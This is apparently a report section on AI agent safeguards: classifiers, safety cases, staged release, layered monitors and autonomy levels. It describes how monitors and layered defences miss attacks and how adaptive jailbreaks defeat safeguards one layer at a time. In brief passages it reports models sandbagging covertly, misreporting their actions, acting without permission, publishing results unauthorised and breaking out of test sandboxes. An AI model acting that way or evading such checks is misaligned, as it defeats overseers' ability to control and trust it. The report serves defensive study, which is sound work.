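Use could grow severalfold before total harm rose if most of the danger comes from commands that look dangerous, but by only 14 percent if it comes from harmless-looking tools. The claim that the safeguard lowers harm per use therefore applies to a particular mix of work, and a company can't support it with a miss rate measured on a different mix.

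The break-even of 2.6 can only illustrate the method, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. It falls to 1.3 if Anthropic's safety systems flag auto mode sessions twice as often as manual ones, and rises to about 5.3 if they flag auto mode sessions half as often.

The calculation also assumes that the additional sessions resemble the old ones, but an overnight run of 400 tool calls and a ten-minute fix each count as one session. If the number of sessions grows by half and the average session becomes 1.75 times as risky because people attempt longer jobs, the two increases together multiply the risk by 2.6. That erases the gain, even though the growth in sessions looks modest. Harm per completed task, or per action that changes something, would be a better measure.

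Only growth in use that the safeguard causes should count. If sessions would have doubled anyway and they quadruple with auto mode, the relevant factor is two. This growth is likely to be largest among the people whose previous habits were safest, because someone who used to approve each command can now leave the agent running all night. People who had already switched off every check gain little new freedom from auto mode, so their use may hardly change while their risk falls.

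A company could accept higher total harm if the extra sessions produced enough useful work. But the benefits and the harm may go to different people. For example, a developer might get her code moved overnight while a colleague in another team loses a database.

### What drivers did with safer cars

Economists call this kind of response risk compensation, and have debated it for decades in road safety. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, which offset the lives the equipment saved and shifted some of the deaths to pedestrians. But in a 2003 study of seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts reduced deaths, though by less than earlier estimates, and found no significant evidence that drivers compensated.

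In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and their drivers drove more aggressively. Better brakes let a driver take bends faster, whereas a seat belt only helps in a crash. Auto mode is more like the brakes, since people adopt it to give an agent longer jobs with fewer interruptions. We can't use data from cars to estimate the size of this effect for agents, but the Munich result is a good reason to measure how people use auto mode after release instead of assuming that their use stays the same.

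### What users know and what a company can undo

People who switch on a research preview have at least had a chance to read the company's warnings, while those who get the feature by default may not know that anything changed. Even a user who has read auto mode's published miss rate can't easily apply it to her own work, because the rate varied so much between tests. Colleagues or customers whose data the agent can reach usually haven't agreed to any of this.

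Users also can't know more than the company does. OpenAI wrote in the safety report for its model GPT-6 Astra that it would probably be unable to detect covert sandbagging, a passage the AI news site Transformer highlighted when the model launched in September 2026. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. If a model can do that undetected, a company may overestimate how well its monitoring works and unknowingly mislead users.

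A company can switch a feature off within hours, but the effects of releasing it are harder to reverse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) mentions a model that published its results without permission. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already copied the method. Users' habits may persist too. If Anthropic withdrew auto mode, its users would have to read permission prompts again after months without them, and some would probably turn the checks off instead, as users did in a quarter of interactive sessions before.

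### The case against early deployment

The opposing view is that a weak safeguard can do more harm than having none, because people give an agent with a safeguard jobs they would never give it otherwise. A manager who hears that a classifier reviews every action may also stop asking what the classifier misses.

In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, argued more broadly against learning from failures in use. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him as saying that releasing systems and fixing them afterwards "guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's error can't cause a catastrophe. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its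 safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

In July, OpenAI defended gradual release by arguing that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do. Robinson could agree with that, but the disagreement is over how much harm the failures will do. A company can responsibly learn from use if the worst outcome is a deleted branch that the developer restores from the repository's history, but not if the first failure takes down a hospital's computers.

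Anthropic and OpenAI decide which tools to put on the market, so they can withhold an agent, or the abilities that make it dangerous, until a better safeguard exists. The usual reply to the charge of false assurance leaves out this option. The reply is that withholding the safeguard leaves people with something worse, which assumes that the agent will be available anyway. That is a fair assumption for the web shop, which has to choose among the tools on the market. The reply also has some merit for Claude Code, since about half of active command-line users had already written rules that allowed some shell commands in advance.

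OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model sometimes misreported its actions and continued tasks without asking permission. If OpenAI had only compared the model with and without an extra check, it would never have considered holding it back. The argument that people will use the agent anyway is therefore much stronger for a customer, or for a company adding checks to an old product, than for a company about to release a new one.

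### Safety cases

A safety case requires the company to set out the five premises so that someone else can challenge them, rather than simply assert them in a launch announcement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal to apply the method to the most capable AI systems, defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unacceptable risk when people use it in a particular setting. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and the people who decide on release receive both the case and the review. They presume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

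A case has four parts, shown here with an invented example for the overnight agent.

| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Under what conditions does the case hold? | This model and classifier, one repository, a test-database password, no live keys |
| Objective | What counts as safe enough? | Fewer than one night in 1,000 ends in damage that the team can't undo |
| Argument | Why does the evidence show that? | The agent can reach little of value, the classifier stops most harmful actions, and backups restore the rest |
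| Evidence | What supports each step? | A search for stray keys, a miss rate on the shop's own cases, a trial restoration from backup |

People most often leave the argument out of a safety case. Buhl and colleagues stress that a list of good practices isn't a safety case, because a developer can follow every item and still have an unsafe system. A test showing that the classifier missed 17 percent is evidence, but the developer still has to explain why that miss rate is low enough for the particular agent and the access it has.

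When the objective is strict, most of the confidence that a system meets it has to come from reasoning about what the system can and can't do. By the 3/n rule, the shop would need 3,000 nights without a loss, or more than eight years, to support its objective by observation alone. In an illustrative case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. Supporting that by observation would take 30 million years of trouble-free operation, so nearly all the confidence has to come from reasoning.

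The case holds only while every condition in its scope holds. If someone copies a live key onto the machine, the shop's argument fails immediately, however good the classifier is. A new model, a new tool, wider network access or a failed backup would also invalidate it. Buhl and colleagues' illustration allows for some improvement in the model's abilities after release, such as from a year of better prompts and supporting software, and requires a new case once the model exceeds that allowance. OpenAI's leaders later proposed something similar for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in Greek, they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, but they don't specify who would enforce this.

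Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that safety cases create false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners in other industries think it does.

#### What safety engineers object to

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write from the tradition that produced safety cases, which the British nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and much of the vocabulary but too little of the method. Engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design, and revise it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written theirs at release, for a finished model, and argued that it is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. An aerospace company could not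 rely on final tests alone to argue that an engine is safe, because the engine's safety comes from decisions that engineers make throughout development.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published AI example for supporting its claim of "no risk" from a new kind of cyberattack with evidence but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision someone has already made.

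The criticism is fair to much of this literature, though less so to Buhl and colleagues, who mention safety cases that start before development and continue through a system's life. Meeting it would also require explanations that AI developers may not yet be able to give, like an engineer's explanation of how a thicker blade reduces the chance of a fracture. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says the company can't rule out rare cases in which something makes a model depart from its normal character. A model that behaves badly in one conversation might then do damage directly or make further damage possible. He adds that no leading AI company has all the infrastructure for a convincing case based on controlling the model from outside.

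Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases separate from security cases because the two fields differ. But the shop's agent needs both in one document, since either an honest mistake or an attacker's planted instruction could lead it to delete the same database.

#### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the method earlier, during training. It calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating rules and incident investigation.

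The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the recommendations. Developers should clean training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes with models from the run, keep agents' records where nobody can alter them, and run a monitor that alerts a person on call and pauses the run automatically. Mowshowitz's outline adds written dissents, approval by senior leaders including the head of safety, the ability to roll back, and a statement of the remaining risk. He thinks the list would greatly improve on current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. That would make the evidence more informative, because it would distinguish an agent that repeatedly tries to escape and fails from one that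 never tries.

These guidelines are material for a safety case as Buhl and colleagues define it, since they list practices without arguing that the practices suffice. OpenAI acknowledges this by calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines answer part of the engineers' criticism by starting during training, but they exclude deployment, so a model falls under different rules before and after it is deployed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a process that connects the two stages, with one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release.

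A safety review is more credible if the reviewer doesn't work for the developer. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims: that training didn't reward a model for subverting its developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims support a safety case better than a list of precautions does, because an outsider can try to refute each one. Apollo will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, and Mowshowitz thinks the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

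### Stages of release

A company can settle the five premises over time by releasing a safeguard in stages, each of which produces evidence that the previous one couldn't.

| Stage | Who relies on the safeguard | Evidence for moving on | Evidence for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Nobody; it judges recorded actions | Few misses on incidents that its designers never saw, and few successes for attackers who studied it | It misses a kind of harm that it should stop |
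| Shadow running | Nobody; it judges live actions | False positives, delays and crashes stay within limits set in advance | Live actions differ from the recorded ones |
| Opt-in preview | Volunteers | Serious harm per user falls, including harm from any extra use | Harm per user rises, or agents and users work around the blocks |
| Default | Everyone who doesn't opt out | Harm stays down in each main group of users | A new model, a new kind of attack or a serious miss |

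Offline replay takes few resources and can include disasters that nobody wants to repeat. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) used retrospective testing to argue that its production safeguards would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, an AI company whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into during a test. Such results tend to overstate how well a safeguard works, because its designers usually already know about the incident. Incidents that the designers haven't seen therefore provide better evidence than famous ones. Replays with a live agent are also inexact. When OpenAI replayed the failures of a model whose internal use it had paused, it cautioned that the agent might not attempt the same action again.

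Shadow running tests the safeguard on real work. For an action classifier, the team can also compare its decisions with users' own. High agreement is weak evidence when users approve 97 percent of requests, because a classifier that allowed everything would also agree 97 percent of the time. The disagreements are more useful. In 10,000 requests, users would refuse about 300, so the team can read them all and see which ones the classifier would have allowed. If many of those were dangerous, the classifier should go back to replay.

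Only a preview can show how people change their behaviour, but people who volunteer for one differ from everyone else. A company can correct for this by giving the feature to a random half of those who ask for it and comparing serious incidents per user between the two halves. Counting incidents per user reflects both the risk of each session and any increase in the number of sessions, so it directly tests whether extra use cancels out the safeguard's benefit. If the safeguard cuts serious harm from 1 in 1,000 sessions to 0.4 in 1,000, each half would need about 30,000 sessions for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, which is manageable for a large company. Anthropic has published no such comparison for auto mode, although the feature spent five months in preview.

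Making the safeguard the default extends it to users who review permission prompts carefully, so good results from a preview among people who disliked the prompts aren't enough to justify the change. The company should have separate results for users who work on live systems, or exclude them from the change, as Anthropic initially did with its Enterprise customers.

A rule for rolling back a deployment works only if people apply it under pressure, so it helps to decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI adopted such a rule for its research runs in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to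 the computation it covers.

Restarting an agent after an incident needs its own test. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes guidance that three US government agencies published in October for companies that train and evaluate highly capable agents. Before a restart, the operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls all work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk. A repaired safeguard in a product also needs a fresh replay and a period in shadow mode, because a change that catches the original failure may block a lot of harmless work.

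## Why use several layers, and how much each one adds

A staged release can show how often one safeguard fails, but safeguards rarely work alone. In the web shop's overnight run, a harmful command has to get past the model's training, the developer's "deny" rules and the auto mode classifier, and a sandbox may limit what it can reach. Engineers call this layered defence, or defence in depth. The safeguards are arranged so that all of them must fail before harm occurs.

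The argument for layers is that no single safeguard is reliable enough and different safeguards miss different cases, so together they miss fewer. There is good evidence that single safeguards are unreliable. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 percent of the time. It is much less certain that different safeguards miss different cases, and the value of adding a layer depends heavily on whether they do.

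The usual picture of layered defence is the Swiss cheese model, from James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this model to AI and traces the practice of layering protections to industries such as nuclear power. Nuclear operators try to make normal operation reliable, but they also install surveillance systems and prepare emergency responses in case it isn't. If every layer failed in the same conditions, though, extra layers would add no protection.

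### Joint misses

The joint miss rate of two safeguards, A and B, is the share of harmful cases that both let through:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If A and B fail independently, A missing a case doesn't change the chance that B misses it, and the joint miss rate is the product of the separate rates. Two layers that each miss 10 percent of cases then miss 1 percent together. If B misses every case that A misses, the pair still misses 10 percent, and B adds nothing. If they never miss the same case, the pair misses nothing. The joint rate can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, and a company can't find it by testing each layer on its own.

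The gap between independent failures and perfectly coinciding ones widens with every layer. Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, they all fail together 10 percent of the time, ten times as often as the single technique.

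All of this assumes that any layer can block an action by itself. Some systems with two classifiers block only when both agree, so they miss more harmful cases and block fewer harmless ones than either classifier would alone. The table assumes that the layers' errors are independent and that each layer misses 10 percent of harmful cases and blocks 1 percent of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases blocked |
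|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10% | 1% |
| Two layers, either can block | 1% | about 2% |
| Two layers, both must agree to block | 19% | 0.01% |

The two stages of auto mode's classifier follow the last arrangement, so in terms of layered defence they count as one layer.

### A person and a classifier judging the same commands

In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers and auto mode judged the same dangerous commands, and the results are detailed enough to calculate the actual joint miss rate, which is the share of those commands that both allowed. Auto mode's classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other counts can be found by subtraction.

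| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers missed 910 of the 1,053 commands, and the classifier missed 116, including 110 that testers also missed. If the two had failed independently, they would have missed about 100 of the same commands (910 × 116 / 1,053). Testers approved 95 percent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 85 percent of those it caught. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

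The person adds so little mainly because they refuse only 14 percent of dangerous commands, and the correlation matters less. Adding the person to the classifier raises the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, and even if their failures were independent, it would have risen only to 90.5 percent. A reviewer who caught 80 percent, independently of the classifier, would have raised it to about 98 percent.

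The order also matters when measuring how much a layer adds, because the gain depends on which safeguards are already in place. Adding the person to the classifier gains 0.6 percentage points, while adding the classifier to the person gains 76.

### Why separately built safeguards fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they proposed having separate teams write the same program so that one version could work where another failed. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that independently written programs did not fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee had shown mathematically a year earlier that programs can fail together because some inputs are harder than others, even if the programs have no fault in common.

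An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 80 percent of attacks are ordinary and 20 percent are hard. Each of two safeguards misses 2 percent of the ordinary attacks and 42 percent of the hard ones, so each misses 10 percent overall. Within each group, they fail independently. Together they miss 3.6 percent of all attacks (0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42²), more than three times the 1 percent expected if their failures were independent across all attacks.

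A researcher who saw only the overall figures might conclude that the safeguards share a flaw, when the attacks may just be hard to detect. A company can fix a shared flaw by replacing one of the safeguards with a different kind, but if the attacks are hard to detect, the replacement will probably miss many of them too.

### Fixed rules and language models

The most relevant measurement for agents comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which collected verdicts from five layers on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a safeguard should have blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text. The other four were language models, called judges, that read the same text and gave a verdict.

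| Pair | Missed separately | Predicted joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

To compare such pairs, Yang converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical separate miss rate)

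The typical rate is the geometric mean of the separate rates. The two judges in the table counted as ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. Across all the pairs, two judges counted as about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules and one judge counted as 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together counted as only 1.65.

These ranges count a judge's request for human review as a miss. This choice matters because one judge flagged 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review, and five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on how those requests were counted. On an overnight run, a request for review works as a block only if the software holds the action until someone can review it in the morning.

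A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added. Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which cut its miss rate on its own from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. The extra rules added nothing to any combination of three judges, because the judges already caught the same cases. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86 percent of harmful actions by itself, but it still caught a few that the judges let through.

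The near match between 1.4 and 1.3 percent makes the evidence for independence look stronger than it is. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but a pre-specified test did not establish that they were independent. The rules and the cases came from the same project, which had patched the rules after some of the cases exposed gaps. The rules missed 53 percent of harmful actions in the one collection whose subject they were not written for. Yang also tested the layers on another research team's collection of risky code, where every layer missed most cases, and the rules and a judge were only about halfway between failing together and failing independently.

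### Seven safeguards around one model

Yang's cases were fixed in advance, so no attacker adapted to the layers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), the revised version of an earlier measurement that Yang discusses, used adaptive attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around each of two small open models from 2023 and ran an automated search for jailbreaks that took account of the safeguard it faced. The safeguards were two filters for unusual text, two probes, a separate guard model that classifies prompts and replies, a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a method that runs altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote.

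With no safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74 percent of harmful requests on Vicuna, the less protected of the two models. The guard model cut this to 3 percent, and the vote cut it to 65 percent. The other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then measured whether pairs of safeguards failed on the same requests, using a correlation that is 0 for unrelated failures and 1 for identical ones. Pairs without the guard model scored between 0.49 and 0.65. Most of this overlap reflects differences between requests rather than weaknesses the safeguards share. Even with no safeguard, the attack succeeds easily on some requests and rarely on others, and two runs of the same attack had a correlation of 0.62. Adjusting for how hard each request was to attack removed 71 percent of the association on Vicuna and 34 percent on the other model, Llama 2.

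A high correlation can also mean that neither safeguard blocks anything. When every safeguard was tested on the same 800 attack prompts, one filter and one probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked a single prompt.

The researchers also attacked combinations of safeguards directly. The table shows four estimates of how often an attack gets past the six weaker safeguards. The 14 percent figure is calculated from the published rates.

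| Method | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six separate success rates | 14% |
| Count the requests on which all six failed when attacked separately | 47% |
| Attack all six together | 57% |
| Use only the best of the six | 65% |

Multiplying the success rates gives a badly wrong answer here because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, which are then counted six times. The 47 percent estimate avoids that mistake but is still too optimistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to safeguards interacting and to attackers adapting to the whole combination. Chance probably contributes too, because automated searches sometimes fail by luck and the estimate leaves out a request if any of the six searches failed.

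Layers add even less protection when an attacker can work on them one at a time. If three independent layers each stop 99 of every 100 blind attempts, only one blind attempt in a million gets through all three. But an attacker who can tell which layer blocked an attempt, and can then get past that layer without undoing earlier progress, may need only a few hundred attempts, because the attempts needed for each layer are added together instead of multiplied. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite other researchers who defeated a series of safeguards this way, one stage at a time.

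### Alignment techniques that share weaknesses

Dung and Mai ask whether overlapping failures also affect alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave as people intend. Their analysis is theoretical. They take seven techniques and consider whether each would fail under seven conditions:

- **Cost:** the technique makes systems so expensive or so much weaker that companies skip it.
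- **Capability jumps:** models become far more capable, or improve suddenly.
- **Early deception:** a model learns to fake good behaviour early in its training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate instead.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
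- **Poor generalisation:** good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, poor generalisation |
| Learning from AI feedback | A model rates the answers using written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
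| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | The same five, plus collusion |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, poor generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | Early deception, poor generalisation |
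| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and their combined skill trains a stronger one | Cost, poor generalisation |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |

The three techniques easiest to add to current training share five weaknesses, so using all three protects a company much less than three independent techniques would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only poor generalisation clearly defeats both. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, although they know of no highly capable system trained with debate.

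They describe the analysis as exploratory, and some entries in their table are debatable. For iterated amplification, they rule out early deception and collusion in the table but write in the text that the technique may be prone to both. We also can't work out from a shared condition how often two techniques would fail in the same case. The table is most useful for choosing which combinations to test.

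### Which differences between layers help

Layers that read the same information will all miss harm that the information doesn't reveal. In the "safe twin" tests of auto mode, for example, ten safeguards that read only the request and the command would do no better than one. Caper could usually tell the twins apart because it observed what the command did.

Chu (2026) argues more generally, in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, that a control on one part of an agent system can't detect an attack confined to another. Chu divides the system into seven parts, including its memory, its tools and its communication with other agents. For example, an attacker might plant false information in an agent's memory weeks before it has any effect, and a filter on today's prompt wouldn't detect it. A check on the agent's actions might still block the resulting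 harmful command, but it wouldn't reveal that the memory is corrupted.

Yang's results are the best evidence that combining fixed rules with a language model works better than combining two language models. Results from Anthropic's misuse detectors also suggest that mixing mechanisms helps, since the scores of a probe and a language-model classifier were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers. But a different mechanism helps only if it catches something. One of the seven text filters that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested used no model, which made it the most distinctive, but it made no difference to the attack on Vicuna.

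Yang found little benefit in using judges from different companies. Pairs that included a DeepSeek judge counted as 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. Yang gave all the judges the same instructions, so judges with different instructions might overlap less. Until someone shows that they do, a second company's model is a weak substitute for a different kind of check.

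**Maintainers.** A developer who writes both the "deny" rules and the classifier's description of the environment may leave another team's staging database out of both. If several safeguards share a settings file, one administrator's mistake can also switch them all off at once. Separate maintainers reduce these risks, but Knight and Leveson's result suggests that separate teams can still fail on the same cases. None of the AI studies here measures how much protection separate maintenance adds.

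### What extra layers cost

The simplest drawback of adding layers is delay. Running three two-second checks in a row on each tool call adds 40 minutes to a run of 400 calls. Running them at the same time cuts the delay to a third but uses just as much computation, and it isn't possible if one layer changes the next one's input.

False positives add up too. If three layers each independently block 1.5 percent of harmless calls, together they block 4.4 percent. The overnight agent would then face about 18 wrong blocks in 400 harmless calls, instead of six with one layer. Layers that tend to block the same harmless calls would add fewer wrong blocks, so using diverse layers to reduce misses can increase false positives.

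Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards and found that combining them made a model refuse many more harmless prompts. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, and with the guard model it refused 26. For 60 of the prompts, the model refused with at least one of the seven safeguards used alone. With all seven combined, it refused 83, including 23 that it had answered with each safeguard alone. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the combination refused 398.

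Those 23 refusals are also an example of complexity. The standing instruction and the voting method both change how the model generates its reply, so together they can cause a refusal that neither causes alone. A company can't find such interactions by testing the parts separately, so it needs to test the whole system and retest it whenever it changes a part or the underlying model.

Adding layers can also diffuse responsibility, with each person relying on someone else to catch the problem. Suppose a careful developer misses 20 percent of dangerous commands. If the company adds a classifier that misses 11 percent, and the two fail independently, together they should miss 2.2 percent. But if the developer now trusts the classifier and approves commands as readily as the paid testers did, she misses 86 percent, and together they miss 9.5 percent. That is still less than the 20 percent she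 missed alone, but more than four times what the company expected.

Teams can do the same thing. The classifier's developers may tolerate a gap because there is a sandbox, and the sandbox's developers may leave a network route open because there is a classifier. Even when every layer has an owner, nobody may be responsible for the joint miss rate, so one person should own that too.

### One strong layer or three weak ones

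Three independent layers that each miss 30 percent of attacks miss 2.7 percent together, which is better than a single layer that misses 5 percent. But Yang's three judges from one company were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent layers. With the same overlap, the three weak layers would miss about 17 percent together, far more than the single layer. To match it, they would have to be equivalent to at least 2.5 independent layers. The single layer would probably also cause less delay and fewer mistaken blocks.

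In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one strong layer, a guard model, let through 3 percent of attacks on its own, while the six other layers together let through 57 percent. Adding those six to the guard reduced successful attacks from nine in 300 to seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but more than tripled the share of harmless prompts refused.

However, a layer may be strong only against the attack that researchers tried. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their test with another kind of attack, in which a language model rewrites the request after seeing the target's reply. This attack made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the original but got past the guard 19 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent with no safeguard. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the guard, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts found without one. The standing instruction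 to refuse, which had been useless against the original attack, held the new one to 7 percent. A company that kept only the guard after the first test would have discarded the layer that worked best against the second attack.

Relying on a single layer is safer if that layer doesn't have to recognise an attack to work. One example is keeping the live payment key off the web shop's machine, whereas three classifiers that watch for misuse of the key would each miss some cases. CaMeL protects an agent's sequence of tool calls in a similar way, within the limits of its design. But removing the payment key doesn't protect the staging database, which needs its own access limit or a backup.

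To decide whether another layer is worthwhile, the shop can test it on the cases its present safeguards miss. At a threshold of 50, its classifier let through 11 of the 100 harmful calls in the test set. The new layer's benefit is the number of those 11 it catches, and its drawbacks include blocking any of the 9,850 harmless calls that the classifier correctly allowed. Eleven cases are too few for a precise answer. If the new layer caught six, the 95 percent interval for its true catch rate on such cases would run from about 23 to 83 percent, so the shop would have to collect more misses before relying on the result.

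## What running unsupervised means, and what failed in 2026

A person can be one of the layers. The web shop's developer could stay at the office and supervise the agent. Supervision covers four separate activities, and the protection she adds depends on which of them she does.

A user authorises the task when she types the request and decides what the agent may access. She approves actions if the software holds each tool call until she accepts it. She can also watch the work as it happens and interrupt it, or review the edits and logs in the morning. Authorisation can rule out a whole job, but she gives it before she knows which steps the agent will take. Approval can stop a harmful action before it happens. If she is only watching, she may notice the action too late to prevent it, though she can still stop the agent from taking another. When she reviews the work afterwards, she can undo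 only what is reversible.

An agent runs unsupervised when nobody approves its actions and nobody who could stop it is watching. Someone has still authorised the task, and someone may review the results later. The term describes a period of operation, so Claude Code in auto mode is supervised while the developer follows along and unsupervised once she goes home.

### A scale of autonomy

Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these rankings back to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. For AI agents, it adopts the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

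| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
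| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and switch the agent off, but can't redirect it |

The levels describe an agent's design, but supervision also depends on who is present. A level 4 agent is unsupervised between its requests if the developer is asleep, while a level 5 agent is supervised if an engineer is reading its logs and can use the off switch.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that works all night but can only do calculations has high autonomy and low agency. It is much less risky to leave unsupervised than an agent that can reach a company's databases.

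To measure autonomy, they propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding more user involvement in each round until it completes enough of them. The less help it needs, the higher its level. Because the test measures only the help an agent needs to finish, an agent that completed every task unaided by breaking out of its sandbox would earn level 5, even though it needs supervision to behave acceptably.

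Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits for most purposes. One exception is a closed environment that keeps an agent's actions from affecting the outside world. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, repeats a 2025 claim that no fully autonomous agent is in operation yet. That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, in which agents worked for days with no user to consult. Those tests also relied on a closed environment, which failed.

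### Four borderline cases

| Case | Does a person approve each action? | Is a person watching who can stop it? | Unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight agent, code reviewed in the morning | No | No | Yes |
| User who approves without reading | In form only | In form only | Yes, in effect |
| Agent watched only by another model | No | No | Yes |
| Agent with an off switch that nobody is near | No | No | Yes |

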